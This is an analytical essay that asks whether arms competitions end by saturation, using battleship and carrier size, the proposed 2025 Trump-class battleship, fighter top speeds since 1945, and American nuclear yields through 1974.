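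Germany and the Soviet Union were also building far above the old limit. The Soviet Union began its *Sovetsky Soyuz* class, of about 58,000 tons, in 1938, and Germany laid down two ships of more than 50,000 tons in 1939. Neither country finished any of them. Britain was a partial exception. In 1938 it announced that for the time being it would not exceed 40,000 tons, as long as other European navies also held back, and it designed its next class to that weight. Dock sizes and cost both favoured the lower figure. This is the closest any navy came to deciding that its ships were big enough, but the promise was conditional, so it was more like a tacit offer.

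Battleships grew again once navies were free to build larger ones, which is strong evidence against the claim that their size had saturated by the 1920s. If 35,000 tons had been about as much as a battleship could use, navies would have kept building at that weight.

The argument that growth was slowing is stronger. *Yamato* was only about a third heavier than the G3, which Britain had ordered sixteen years earlier. Had weight kept rising at the pace of 1905–21, a battleship begun in 1937 would have weighed about 130,000 tons. No navy built anything like that, and the docks, harbours and canals of the time could not have handled it. But by 1937 navies had spent fifteen years, including a depression, designing to a limit of 35,000 tons, and *Yamato* exceeded that by more than 80 per cent. Costs and physical limits would probably have curbed growth sooner or later, but they had not stopped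 it by 1940.

### Aircraft outrange the gun

A battleship could hit only targets within range of its guns. Hone puts the longest hits battleships scored in battle at 26,000 yards, just under 13 nautical miles. By the late 1930s a carrier's aircraft could strike targets 150 miles away. The area a ship can threaten grows with the square of its reach, so a carrier could threaten more than a hundred times as much sea as a battleship could.

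This made another 10,000 tons less useful. Extra weight had always allowed a larger gun or thicker armour, and both mattered because the enemy's battleships were making the same improvements and fighting at the same range. Even *Yamato*'s 18-inch guns had a maximum range of about 23 nautical miles. No increase in size would have extended that to 150, and a ship with twice the armour still could not hit back at a carrier it could not see.

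Hone says that carriers did not replace battleships at once. Early in the war their aircraft could sink isolated ships, or ships in harbour as at Pearl Harbor, but an admiral still needed a balanced fleet to control an area of sea. As carriers improved, the older American battleships moved to bombarding beaches before landings. On 7 April 1945 eleven American carriers sent almost 300 aircraft against *Yamato*, which hit it with more than fifteen bombs and torpedoes and sank it in about two hours.

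Navies had already decided on size by then. After losing four carriers at Midway in June 1942, Japan converted the third *Yamato*-class hull into a carrier. The United States suspended the *Montana*s in 1942 and cancelled them in July 1943, because it needed the steel and the shipyards for carriers, escorts and landing craft. Both governments were choosing where the next ton of steel would do most good, and in that sense they followed the stopping rule exactly, but they did so under the pressure of war.

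After 1945 the United States had no rival left in battleship building. The Soviet navy concentrated on bombers and submarines, and each *Iowa* needed a crew of nearly 2,000, who Hone judged could serve better elsewhere. Only one of the four *Iowas* was still in commission by 1950. The US Navy brought the other three back for the Korean War and used *Iowas* again off Vietnam and in the Middle East, always to bombard the shore. It had retired the last by 1993.

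### Carriers grew and then levelled off

The 1922 treaty had also limited carriers to 27,000 tons each, with an exception for ships converted from battle cruisers, and had limited Britain and the United States to 135,000 tons of carriers apiece. The US Navy designed some of its early carriers around the tonnage it had left. Once those limits ended, carriers grew quickly. The figures here are for ships with full fuel and stores.

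| US carrier class | First ship in service | Approximate weight, fully loaded (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| *Essex* | 1942 | 36,000 |
| *Midway* | 1945 | 60,000 |
| *Forrestal* | 1955 | 80,000 |
| *Enterprise* | 1961 | 93,000 |
| *Nimitz* | 1975 | 100,000 |
| *Gerald R. Ford* | 2017 | 100,000 |

The weight more than doubled between 1942 and 1955 and has hardly changed since 1975. No treaty limited it, and the Soviet Union was still a rival for the first sixteen years after 1975.

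Aircraft probably explain most of the plateau. A carrier's weapon is its aircraft, and once a deck is long enough to launch and land them, more length adds little to how far they can fly. The *Forrestal* class was so large because the navy wanted to operate the A-3 Skywarrior, a nuclear bomber that could weigh 82,000 pounds at take-off. Later carrier aircraft were no heavier. The F-14 fighter weighed up to about 74,000 pounds and today's F/A-18E about 66,000. A longer deck could hold more aircraft, but crews can launch and recover only so many at a time, and a second carrier can operate in a different location.

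This looks more like saturation than anything in the battleship's history, but it is weak evidence about races because the US Navy was hardly in one. The Soviet Union's largest finished carrier was little more than half the weight of a *Nimitz*, and a larger one was scrapped on the slipway when the country broke up. American carriers reached the size that suited their aircraft, which Huntington would not have counted as racing. A closer test may be coming, as China's third carrier, the *Fujian*, entered service in November 2025 at about 80,000 tons.

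Carriers have kept getting more expensive since their weight levelled off. A *Nimitz*-class carrier took seven to eight years to build and a *Ford* takes ten to eleven, according to the US Congressional Budget Office's *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (2026). *Trump-class battleship could cost almost as much as an aircraft carrier* (Roza, 2026) puts the cost of a *Ford* at $22.2 billion. The navy now expects one of the class, the *Doris Miller*, only in 2034, because work on the ship ahead of it has run late (Ceder, 2026, *Future aircraft carrier Doris Miller delayed until 2034*). Builders keep putting more into a ship of the same size, so its cost can keep rising even when its weight doesn't.

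### Agreement, cost and substitution

Battleships stopped getting heavier twice, but neither case meets the test for saturation. In 1922 the naval powers stopped by agreement, and growth resumed in nearly every navy that could afford it as soon as one of them withdrew. In 1942 and 1943 the United States and Japan stopped while at war with each other. When the war ended, Japan had no navy and the remaining rivals had no use for battleships.

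Cost mattered mainly because it pushed governments to negotiate. It was also why the US Navy took the *Iowa*s out of service when they had nothing to fight. Except perhaps in Britain in 1938, cost alone never led a government to decide that its next battleship should be no heavier than the last.

Naval rivalry shifted to cruisers under the treaties and to carriers during the war, then to submarines and missiles. Carriers themselves grew for thirty years. The battleship is therefore a poor example of a competition that limited itself, because it lost its value to another weapon. The Washington Treaty even helped carriers replace battleships. It cancelled the capital ships of 1920–21, leaving the United States and Japan with large, fast hulls that they could keep only by converting them into carriers.

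### The American battleship plan of 2025

On 22 December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of guided-missile battleships, as part of what he called the Golden Fleet. A Congressional Research Service paper, reproduced in the Australian Naval Institute's *Report to Congress on new Trump-class*, describes them as the first battleships the US Navy would buy since the Second World War. The first is to be the USS *Defiant*. By May 2026 the navy had decided to power the ships with the same nuclear reactor as the *Ford*-class carriers.

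The Trump-class battleships would weigh between 35,000 and 41,000 tons and carry missiles, lasers and a rail gun, which fires shells by electromagnetic force, according to Breaking Defense's *First Trump-class battleship could cost more than $23B* (2026). At 35,000 tons, one would be about three and a half times the size of an *Arleigh Burke* destroyer and the largest surface combatant in the world, a category that excludes carriers. It would still be small by older battleship standards, because the 35,000 tons is a fully loaded weight and a 1937 battleship built to the treaty limit weighed about 45,000 tons loaded.

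*Defiant* would also lack the toughness that made the older ships battleships. Hone points out that thick armour and watertight compartments let those ships take heavy damage and keep fighting, while *Defiant* would rely on electronics to fight, and a single hit could ruin them. It would therefore have to avoid hits, and he thinks a fleet does that best by having more ships and spreading them out.

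Hone compares the ships by launch cells, the vertical tubes that hold most of a modern warship's missiles. The announced battleship design has 128 cells on 35,000 tons. Three *Arleigh Burke*s have 288 on 30,000 tons, and he expects them to cost less. Two *Zumwalt*-class destroyers, also totaling 30,000 tons, would have 160 cells and 24 hypersonic missiles, twice as many as the battleship. Sims won the argument for size in 1906 because guns had to be close together to hit the same target. Missiles fired from ships many miles apart can hit the same target, so putting them all on one hull has lost most of its advantage.

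CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026) estimates that fifteen ships would cost about $275 billion through 2056, in 2026 dollars, with about $23 billion for the first and an average of $18 billion for the rest. The navy estimated $157 billion, or $10.4 billion each, though Roza notes that this left out nuclear propulsion, which was added later. Propulsion explains only part of the gap, since CBO estimated $243 billion even for a conventionally powered fleet. Most of the rest comes from CBO's assumption that shipbuilding costs will rise faster than inflation, as they usually have. Trump has spoken of 25 ships, which Senator Jeff Merkley, who requested the analysis, says would cost $455 billion, according to Columbia Gorge News.

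CBO acknowledges that the ships would add considerable firepower, and that each, with nuclear cruise missiles aboard, would outgun everything in the fleet except the ballistic-missile submarines. But it warns that putting so much on a few large ships conflicts with the navy's plan to spread its firepower out. Building them would also require shipyards to more than double the tonnage of large surface combatants they produce by 2035, while most of their existing programmes are late. According to WorkBoat, the navy would probably shelve its next-generation destroyer to make room.

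Hone thinks the navy's leaders accepted the battleship partly as a symbol, to draw public attention and money to a fleet that has been short of both. Smith and Courtney, two senior Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee, call it an "ill-conceived vanity project". No rival is building anything comparable, so the ships would not restart the old race in size even if the navy gets them.

It is doubtful that these ships will be built. For fiscal 2027 the navy asked for about $1 billion to start buying parts and $837 million for research. It planned to buy the first ship in 2028 and the second in 2030. *Bipartisan headwinds buffet $1B 'anomaly' for Trump battleship* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that by July 2026 three defence committees, all with Republican majorities, had called the $1 billion premature. House appropriators were willing to provide it but complained that the navy had not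 finished the design or settled its requirements. The Senate's defence authorisation bill included none of the money. The House version allowed it but barred a contract for the first ship until the navy secretary certified that the ship's weapons were mature.

The White House then tried to put the $1 billion in a stopgap funding bill, but Senate appropriators left it out, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate's stopgap funding bill rejects special requests for Trump battleship, munitions* (2026). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Opposition to the battleship had already been growing in both parties, according to Trevithick and Altman's *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (2026). Later that month the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* set out $42 billion for shipbuilding but did not list the battleship. The naval blogger CDR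 Salamander calls the battleship "a dead program walking" in *So, the Defense Appropriations Bill Just Dropped* (2026). The new Congress, which takes over in January 2027, will decide on the roughly $17 billion that the navy plans to request for the first ship.

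## Fighter speed since 1945

The top speed of fighter aircraft tripled between 1945 and 1956 and has hardly changed since. The best propeller fighters of the Second World War reached about 700 km/h. The American F-104, which was in production by 1956, could exceed Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound), which is about 2,100 km/h at the heights where jets fly fastest. The US Air Force has announced a speed of "Mach 2+" for the F-47, the fighter it is now developing.

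No treaty ever limited how fast a fighter could fly, and the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals for 35 years after speeds levelled off. American officials recorded that they turned down faster aircraft mainly because the extra speed cost more than it was worth. Fighter speed is therefore a much better candidate for saturation than battleship size. But the two countries kept competing in the air, shifting their effort to missiles, sensors and stealth.

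### The climb to Mach 2

Speed had been valuable since the First World War because it let a pilot choose whether to fight. Kapur (2021), in *Trends in Military Aviation Technology*, compares fighters flying at 200 and 180 km/h. The faster pilot could open or close a gap of 300 metres in about a minute, at a time when pilots had to get within about 50 metres to hit anything.

Speed also helped a pilot attack by surprise. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) works through a typical attack from behind in the 1940s. The victim was likely to notice an approaching fighter at about 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km), and the attacker's guns were effective at about 200 metres. A propeller fighter gaining on its victim at 140 knots covered the distance between those two points in about 35 seconds. The pilot of a German Me-262, an early jet, could do it in 21 seconds.

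Propellers limited further gains because the blade tips move faster than the aircraft and reach the speed of sound first. Jet engines removed that limit. In 1953 the American F-100 became the first jet fighter to fly faster than sound in level flight, and by the mid-1950s the F-104 and the Soviet MiG-21 were designed for Mach 2.

The threat of nuclear bombers gave air forces another reason to want speed, because defenders had to stop the bombers far from their targets. An interceptor (a fighter built to shoot down bombers) needs about 17 minutes to cover 500 nautical miles at Mach 3 and about 26 minutes at Mach 2. In the extra time, a bomber flying at 500 knots gets about 70 nautical miles closer to its target.

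In 1956, engineers had good reason to expect fighters to keep getting faster. That September, the American test pilot Milburn Apt flew the rocket-powered X-2 at Mach 3.2, then lost control in a turn and died. According to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, record-setting fighters and experimental aircraft had each gained a full Mach number in three years. The Air Force had just ordered the X-15, a research aircraft meant to fly above Mach 6, and Republic Aviation was working on the F-103, a fighter designed for Mach 3.7. If fighters had kept gaining one Mach number every three years, they would have reached Mach 7 by 1971.

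### American Mach 3 projects, 1957–68

Republic had designed the F-103 for a 1949 interceptor competition. The design lost, but the Air Force liked the idea enough to keep funding it. The engine was to work as a turbojet at lower speeds. Above Mach 3 the turbojet would shut down and the engine would work as a ramjet, which has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's speed to compress the incoming air. The canopy lay flush with the fuselage, so the pilot would have looked ahead through a periscope.

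Republic promised that the aircraft would cruise above Mach 3, but an independent Air Force evaluation put its sustained speed at just over Mach 2.5 (Landis 2020, *Triplesonic Interceptors*). By 1955 the project had serious technical problems and little money, and the Air Force cancelled it in August 1957 before it had flown. The historian Joshua Stoff, quoted in Defense Media Network's *What Might Have Been*, blames the high cost. Spending on ballistic missiles was also rising quickly that year, while the Air Force's budget was not.

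The next attempt was North American Aviation's F-108, which was to fight at Mach 3 a thousand nautical miles from its base. The Air Force planned to follow 31 early aircraft with 480 more. It cancelled the F-108 in September 1959, when it could not find the money. General Thomas White, the Air Force's chief of staff, later told Congress that the service could have only one Mach 3 aircraft, and that he had lost sleep over choosing between the F-108 and the B-70 bomber.

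An official history by the US Air Defense Command (ADC) describes how defence against bombers lost its priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Air Force wanted long-range missiles more urgently than interceptors. The history also includes White's 1960 testimony to Congress that air defence "could absorb the national budget" and still not guarantee that every bomber would be stopped. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force had also acquired better information about the Soviet threat.

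The B-70 was a bomber, but its fate mattered for fighters because each side's interceptors had to catch the other side's bombers. The Air Force wanted 62 B-70s. By the end of 1959, Eisenhower's White House had cut the programme to a prototype under pressure from budget director Maurice Stans, who favoured missiles. In May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at about 70,000 feet, the height at which the B-70 was supposed to be safe.

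Presidential politics briefly revived the B-70 bomber. In *Statement by Senator John F. Kennedy on Development of the B-70* (1960), issued six days before the election, Kennedy called it a "vital weapon" and attacked the Republicans for moving slowly. Less than five months later, as president, he cut it back again. In *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), he argued that American missiles made a B-70 fleet "unnecessary and economically unjustifiable". He also cited the bomber's cost and vulnerability, and said it would not be ready in numbers until well after 1965. He kept a few prototypes to study flight at Mach 3 and put the saving at $1.4 billion.

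The last of these aircraft came much closer to service. Lockheed adapted the A-12, a Mach 3 spy plane it had built for the CIA, into an armed interceptor, the YF-12A, and three of them flew. On 1 May 1965 they set records of 80,257 feet and 2,070 miles an hour, and in tests their crews launched seven missiles with one failure. In the last test, a crew flying at Mach 3.2 and 75,000 feet fired at a drone bomber 500 feet above the ground, and the missile took off part of the drone's tail.

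The Air Defense Command (ADC) wanted 93 of the production version, the F-12B, and thought that would be enough to protect the whole country. It needed new interceptors because, according to ADC's *The Fighter Interceptor Force*, production had stopped in 1961 and the force had shrunk from 805 aircraft at the end of that year to 688 by the middle of 1964.

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, refused to buy the F-12B. Alain Enthoven's Office of Systems Analysis had concluded that the Soviet bomber threat did not require so fast an aircraft and that slower, cheaper interceptors would do. McNamara's staff were applying similar reasoning to nuclear forces. Congress repeatedly voted money for the F-12B, but McNamara would not spend it. He also ordered Lockheed to destroy the tools for building the F-12B and related aircraft. Ben Rich, who later ran Lockheed's design shop, recalled that staff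 had tried to hide them. The Air Force formally ended the program in January 1968.

McNamara's decision on the F-12B is the best evidence that speed had saturated. The aircraft worked, and the Soviet Union was still hostile and still had bombers, but he decided that the next step was not worth its price. Congress disagreed, which makes the evidence less strong. The two earlier interceptors are weaker evidence because the F-103 was failing technically and the F-108 lost funding to other programs within a fixed budget. Those programs included missiles, so the Air Force was already replacing one kind of weapon with another.

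### The MiG-25

The Soviet Union put an aircraft capable of nearly Mach 3, the MiG-25, into service around 1970. The Mikoyan design bureau began work on it around 1960 to intercept American bombers and spy planes flying at about Mach 3, and it first flew in 1964. Its normal limit was Mach 2.83, and pilots who exceeded Mach 3 risked destroying the engines.

Few people in the West knew what the MiG-25 was really like until 1976, when a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected to Japan in one. The American and Japanese engineers who took it apart found a large, heavy aircraft made mostly of nickel steel. It was very fast in a straight line, but it turned poorly and burned too much fuel to go far at top speed. By the time squadrons received the MiG-25, the United States had given up the B-70. The MiG-25 could still chase the SR-71, an unarmed relative of the YF-12A, but only a few dozen SR-71s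 existed.

The American response to the MiG-25 shows how little value officers put on more speed. When the aircraft first appeared in public in 1967, they took it for a formidable all-round fighter, and their alarm helped win support for a new American fighter, the F-15. Yet they did not ask for an aircraft that could outrun the MiG-25. The F-15 could reach about Mach 2.5, and its designers concentrated on tight turns, fast climbing and a large radar.

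Soviet designers then also stopped raising top speeds. The MiG-31, which replaced many MiG-25s from 1981, has the same top speed of Mach 2.83. The improvements were in its radar, which let the crew fire at four targets at once, and its missiles, which could reach more than 100 km. Less is public about how Soviet officials made this choice than about McNamara's, so the evidence for it is mostly the aircraft itself.

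### Heat, turning and fuel

Air gets hot when an aircraft's nose or wing edges bring it to a stop, because its energy of motion turns into heat. Its temperature in kelvin is multiplied by 1 + 0.2M², where M is the Mach number. At Mach 2 the factor is 1.8, so high-altitude air heats from about 217 kelvin (−56 °C) to about 391 kelvin (117 °C).

Turns also get wider as speed rises. Kapur gives the radius of a turn as V²/(g tan θ), where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the aircraft's bank angle. In a 5 g turn, where the pilot feels five times his normal weight, the bank angle is about 78 degrees and its tangent is 4.9. At Mach 1, or 295 metres a second, the radius is 295² / (9.81 × 4.9), which is about 1,800 metres.

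| Mach number | Temperature where the air stops | Turn radius at 5 g | Time to reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13 °C | 1.8 km | 19 seconds |
| 2 | 117 °C | 7.2 km | 39 seconds |
| 2.5 | 215 °C | 11.3 km | 48 seconds |
| 3 | 334 °C | 16.3 km | 58 seconds |

Ordinary aircraft aluminium weakens if it stays much hotter than about 130 °C. An aluminium fighter can fly faster than Mach 2 for a few minutes, since the metal takes time to heat up, and designers can use titanium or steel in the hottest places. But an aircraft that cruises at Mach 3 needs those metals nearly everywhere. The B-70's builders used stainless steel, and Lockheed used titanium for the SR-71.

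Titanium is lighter than steel but was very hard to work with. Lockheed's drill bits wore out after seventeen holes. Ink from some marking pens ate through the metal, and bolt heads broke off in the heat because traces of cadmium from the workers' wrenches had weakened them. Panels welded in summer fell apart, while those welded in winter held, until the engineers noticed that workers had been washing the parts in tap water, to which the city added more chlorine in summer.

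Heat affects the engine as well. At Mach 3 the air reaches the engine at more than 300 °C, and the compressor heats it further. The turbine blades can withstand only so much heat, so the hotter the incoming air, the less fuel the engine can burn. Republic's engineers reportedly limited the F-103 to Mach 3 for this reason, well short of the Mach 3.7 in the design.

This makes each increase in speed harder than the last. Going from Mach 2 to Mach 2.5 adds about 98 °C, and going from Mach 2.5 to Mach 3 adds another 119 °C. It is not an absolute barrier, since the X-15 reached Mach 6.7.

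The turning circle is a more immediate problem in a fight. Stillion, a former Air Force officer, puts the distance at which pilots can reliably spot an unexpected aircraft at about two nautical miles, or 3.7 km. A 5 g circle is 3.6 km across at Mach 1, so two fighters can only just keep each other in view. At Mach 2 it is more than 14 km across. A pilot who wants to fight at close range has to slow down and cannot use the top speed that was so expensive to achieve.

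Some engineers saw this at the time. Multhopp (1965), in *The Challenge of the Performance Spectrum for Military Aircraft*, argued for designing an aircraft around the speed at which it does its work, "rather than for top speeds which see little use". He thought slow, agile aircraft were best for close combat, and that designers should go to hypersonic speeds, above Mach 5, where fast action really mattered.

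Flying faster also uses more fuel. To go much beyond Mach 1, most fighters need an afterburner, which sprays extra fuel into the exhaust. Stillion reports that at sea level, the afterburner on the engine in most F-16s raises thrust by 70 per cent, from 17,000 pounds to 29,000, but multiplies fuel use by more than four and a half, from 12,000 pounds an hour to 55,000. An F-16 carries about 7,000 pounds of fuel internally, which would last less than eight minutes at that rate. Even the F-22, which can cruise above Mach 1 without an afterburner, has a shorter range at that speed. Stillion estimates that an aircraft able to fight 800 nautical miles from its base when cruising at Mach 0.8 could go only 600 at Mach 1.8.

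In the 1940s a faster attacker always gave the defender less warning, but lately speed has started to make surprise harder. Many modern fighters carry sensors that detect the heat of other aircraft. A supersonic aircraft is hot and pushes a large cone of heated air along with it. Stillion calculates that an aircraft that accelerates from Mach 0.8 to Mach 1 can be detected from about twice as far. Because it covers the distance only 25 per cent faster, the defender gets 1.7 times as much warning. The warning time shortens again at higher speeds, but at Mach 2.2 it is still 1.3 times as long as at Mach 0.8.

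### Fifty years of air combat

Stillion used records of actual fights to test the value of speed. He compiled a database of 1,467 confirmed victories over fixed-wing combat aircraft between 1965 and 2013 from claims collected by the Air Combat Information Group, a group of air warfare researchers. Pilots overstate their successes, and he thinks the true number is probably less than half that. He uses the data mainly to track which weapons pilots used, where exaggeration should matter less.

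Guns gave way to missiles, slowly at first. Early missiles worked badly because their designers had meant them for use against bombers flying straight and level. In the American air campaign of 1965–68 over North Vietnam, 8 per cent of the Sparrow missiles fired and about 15 per cent of the Sidewinders brought down their targets. The Israeli Air Force's record is a good test of the trend because the force fought repeatedly over a dozen years.

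| Period | Victories claimed by Israeli pilots | With guns | Share with guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1967 war | 66 | 62 | 94% |
| Rest of 1967 to 1969 | 92 | 80 | 87% |
| January 1970 to October 1973 | 112 | 65 | 58% |
| October 1973 war | 164 | 83 | 51% |
| Rest of the 1970s | 16 | 3 | 19% |

After the October 1973 war, pilots of all countries claimed 498 victories, 440 of them with missiles and 30 with guns. Early heat-seeking missiles could only follow an aircraft's hot exhaust, so a pilot still had to get behind the enemy, and speed helped with that. From the late 1970s, a pilot could fire newer versions of the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, from any direction. Since 1990, most victories have come from beyond visual range, against aircraft the pilot has seen only on a screen.

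Because weapon counts do not show how fast aircraft flew, Stillion relies on the 1991 Gulf War, for which researchers interviewed the allied pilots in detail. Coalition crews shot down 33 Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft. In 27 of those cases, a radar aircraft found and identified the target before the fighters did, usually when it was still more than 70 nautical miles away. Sixteen of the fights took place beyond visual range, and only four involved much manoeuvring. No American aircraft exceeded 650 knots, about Mach 1, in these fights, although some Iraqi aircraft flew at 700 knots or more.

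One fight on the first day shows why. Two Iraqi MiG-21s flew at supersonic speed towards four American F/A-18s on a bombing mission, closing at 1,200 knots. The crew of a radar aircraft warned the Americans when the MiGs were 15 nautical miles away, which gave them 45 seconds. A pilot in the 1940s usually had less when a propeller fighter came up behind him. Two of the Americans each destroyed a MiG within 20 seconds. With the more usual warning at 70 nautical miles, they would have had three and a half minutes.

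However, the Gulf War is weak evidence for a general rule. The Americans had better radar, better missiles and many more aircraft than the Iraqis, so they seldom needed high speed. Most fighters also cannot reach their advertised top speed with bombs or spare fuel tanks under their wings, or in the thicker air at low altitude. A MiG-25 fired the missile that brought down the only allied aircraft Iraq destroyed in air combat, an F/A-18 on the opening night. In Scientific American's *Future “Top Guns” Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft*, Stillion himself said only that speed and agility may be becoming less valuable.

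### Missiles, sensors and stealth

When the Air Force cancelled the F-108, it kept paying for the aircraft's radar and long-range missile. Both went into the YF-12A. When that programme ended too, the US Navy used later versions of them in the F-14, a fighter with a top speed of about Mach 2.3. The navy's missile, the Phoenix, could hit an aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. Iran bought F-14s from the United States, and Stillion counts 62 victories that Iranian crews won with the Phoenix in the war against Iraq in the 1980s.

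A missile that reaches 100 nautical miles does much of the Mach 3 interceptor's job, because it lets a defender stop a bomber farther out without flying there. Many air-to-air missiles reach about Mach 4, faster than any fighter. They can fly this fast because their flights last only a minute or two, which leaves little time to heat up. They also need no fuel to return and carry no pilot who would black out in a hard turn.

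Long-range missiles were little use until crews could tell whom they were shooting at. In Vietnam American pilots could see aircraft on radar at 15 nautical miles or more, but they usually had to get close enough to recognise them by eye and made only two confirmed kills from beyond visual range. So the competition moved to sensors. By 1971 the Air Force had a device that could detect North Vietnamese MiGs at up to 60 nautical miles by triggering the equipment they used to identify themselves to their own side. By 1991 fighter radars could find targets at 40 nautical miles, even when the targets were flying low. Later fighters could recognise an aircraft's type from the radar reflections off its spinning engine blades.

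Stealth restored the surprise that speed could no longer provide. A radar pulse spreads out on the way to the target and its echo spreads out again on the way back, so a radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's reflecting area. Cutting that area a hundredfold shortens the range by 68 per cent. Designers therefore needed enormous reductions to gain much, and they achieved them. Stillion cites an unclassified comparison of the F-22's reflecting area to that of a metal marble, or about 0.0002 square metres. A radar that can detect an ordinary fighter with a reflecting area of one square metre at 40 nautical miles would detect the marble at about five.

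An attacker closing at 1,200 knots covers those five miles in about 15 seconds. For an ordinary fighter detected at 40 miles to give its opponent the same short warning, the two aircraft would have to close at around 10,000 knots, or about Mach 17. No fighter that fast could have been built at any price, which is the main reason the next increase in speed was worth so little once radar had improved.

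### Current fighters and the case for speed

These are top speeds published by air forces and manufacturers, which generally apply to an aircraft at high altitude without heavy loads.

| Fighter | Country | In service | Top speed (Mach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-104 | US | 1958 | 2.0 |
| F-4B | US | 1961 | 2.1 |
| MiG-25 | Soviet Union | about 1970 | 2.8 |
| F-15 | US | 1976 | 2.5 |
| MiG-31 | Soviet Union | 1981 | 2.8 |
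| F/A-18E | US | 2001 | 1.8 |
| F-22 | US | 2005 | about 2 |
| F-35 | US | 2015 | 1.6 |
| J-20 | China | 2017 | about 2 |
| Su-57 | Russia | 2020 | about 2 |
| F-47 | US | in development | above 2 |

The US Navy's main fighter is about 13 per cent slower than the one it flew in 1963, and the F-35, which the United States and its allies are buying in larger numbers than any other modern fighter, is slower still. Speed would normally stay level if it had only saturated, so the fall suggests that designers have given up some speed for other qualities, mostly stealth, range and room for equipment. China has not published speeds for the large tailless combat aircraft that observers first photographed in flight in December 2024.

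Sustained speed has improved since the 1960s, though a chart of top speeds does not show it. A fighter of the 1960s could hold Mach 2 for only a few minutes, while the F-22 can cruise at more than Mach 1.5 without using its afterburners.

Stillion accepts that speed still helps a pilot in two ways. A missile launched at 1,000 knots flies much farther than the same missile launched at 500, and a faster pilot can get away after firing. He expects the second advantage to shrink as missile range increases.

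In *Future Air Force Needs for Survivability* (2006), a US National Research Council committee reviewed seven studies of how aircraft survive enemy defences. It found that stealth helped more against missiles fired from the ground and speed helped more against enemy fighters. Very stealthy aircraft could survive, as could hypersonic ones and many combinations in between. The committee had hoped to find a single best balance of stealth and speed but could not. It also warned that the studies had looked only briefly at enemy fighters, where speed was supposed to help.

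The strongest practical worry is what happens when the long-range plan fails. In The National Interest's *The Speed Of a Fighter Jet Is Just As Important*, Alex Hollings argues that in a battle with hundreds of aircraft some enemies will get close unseen, and that an F-35 pilot surprised by a Chinese J-20 could not outrun it. He quotes Ward Carroll, a former F-14 crewman, as saying that "stealth doesn't work against bullets". Hollings adds that before Vietnam, American planners thought close combat was finished, and that the American ratio of kills to losses fell from 10:1 in Korea to about 2:1 in Vietnam.

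The comparison with Korea is shaky because the 10:1 figure rests on pilots' claims. Stillion compares American and Soviet records for December 1950 to July 1951 and finds about 1.4 Soviet fighters lost for each American one. But the warning about Vietnam is fair. American crews there had missiles that had hit their targets about two-thirds of the time in tests, but in combat the enemy pilots maneuvered. No two air forces with modern stealth fighters have fought each other, so nobody knows how often their pilots would come within sight of one another.

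Hollings hoped that the next American fighter would prioritize speed again. In 2025, the Air Force published its first figures for that fighter, the F-47. They put it in the same speed class as the F-22, with a combat radius of more than 1,000 nautical miles, about 70 per cent larger than the F-22's.

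## How nuclear planners decided how much explosive power was enough, 1945–1974

Nuclear weapons grew much faster than fighters did, and they stopped growing almost as suddenly. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons (50 million tons), more than 3,000 times as powerful. No country has set off a larger one since. The combined power of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 and had fallen by 59 per cent by 1974.

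Explosive power is one of the better candidates for a competition that ended by saturation, because very large bombs waste most of their energy, the United States could have built bigger ones, and no treaty limited the yield of the weapons it kept. But the competition moved to other measures as American planners replaced large bombs with smaller, more accurate warheads. In the 1960s the Defense Department worked out how much destruction would be enough. People who did that work later disagreed about whether it had decided the size of the American force or only justified it.

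### Yields up to 1961

The first bombs got their energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei, and its designers can raise the yield by adding fuel. The first full American test of a hydrogen bomb, in 1952, yielded about 10 megatons. A test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what the designers had expected. The largest bomb the United States ever put into service, around 1960, yielded about 25 megatons.

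From the start, many of the atomic scientists opposed the hydrogen bomb and thought it would be better than a fission bomb only against a few of the largest cities, according to the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (*Nuclear Heuristics*, ed. Zarate and Sokolski, 2009). The economist Charles Hitch found in 1952 that it was also much more effective against military targets and war industry. But Hitch was mainly considering 25-megaton bombs, half of which would miss by at least half a mile and usually by well over a mile.

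The Soviet bomb of 1961 was mostly a political demonstration. It weighed about 27 tons, and the bomber that carried it had to fly without its bomb-bay doors. The designers had planned for 100 megatons, then replaced some of the uranium with lead, which halved the yield and cut the fallout. When Nikita Khrushchev announced the test in advance, the White House replied that the United States had known how to build bombs of 50 to 100 megatons since 1957 and did not need them. American purchases support that claim, though the White House had an obvious interest in belittling the test. The government never bought a bomb larger than 25 megatons, although it had the knowledge and money to do so and its rival had just tested a larger one.

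In 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which made bombs of this size almost impossible to test. The United States had already decided against them.

### The American total

The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official totals, which include short-range weapons as well as those meant for the Soviet homeland. The average yields here are the total explosive power divided by the number of weapons, which the department released only for years up to 1961.

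| Year | Weapons | Total yield (megatons) | Average yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 0.03 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 0.2 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3.2 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1.1 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 0.5 |
| 1964 | – | 16,944 | – |
| 1967 | – | 12,786 | – |
| 1970 | – | 9,695 | – |
| 1974 | – | 8,325 | – |

The average explosive power per weapon peaked in 1957. Over the next three years the number of weapons more than tripled, while their total explosive power rose by only 17 per cent. The total then fell by almost half in one year.

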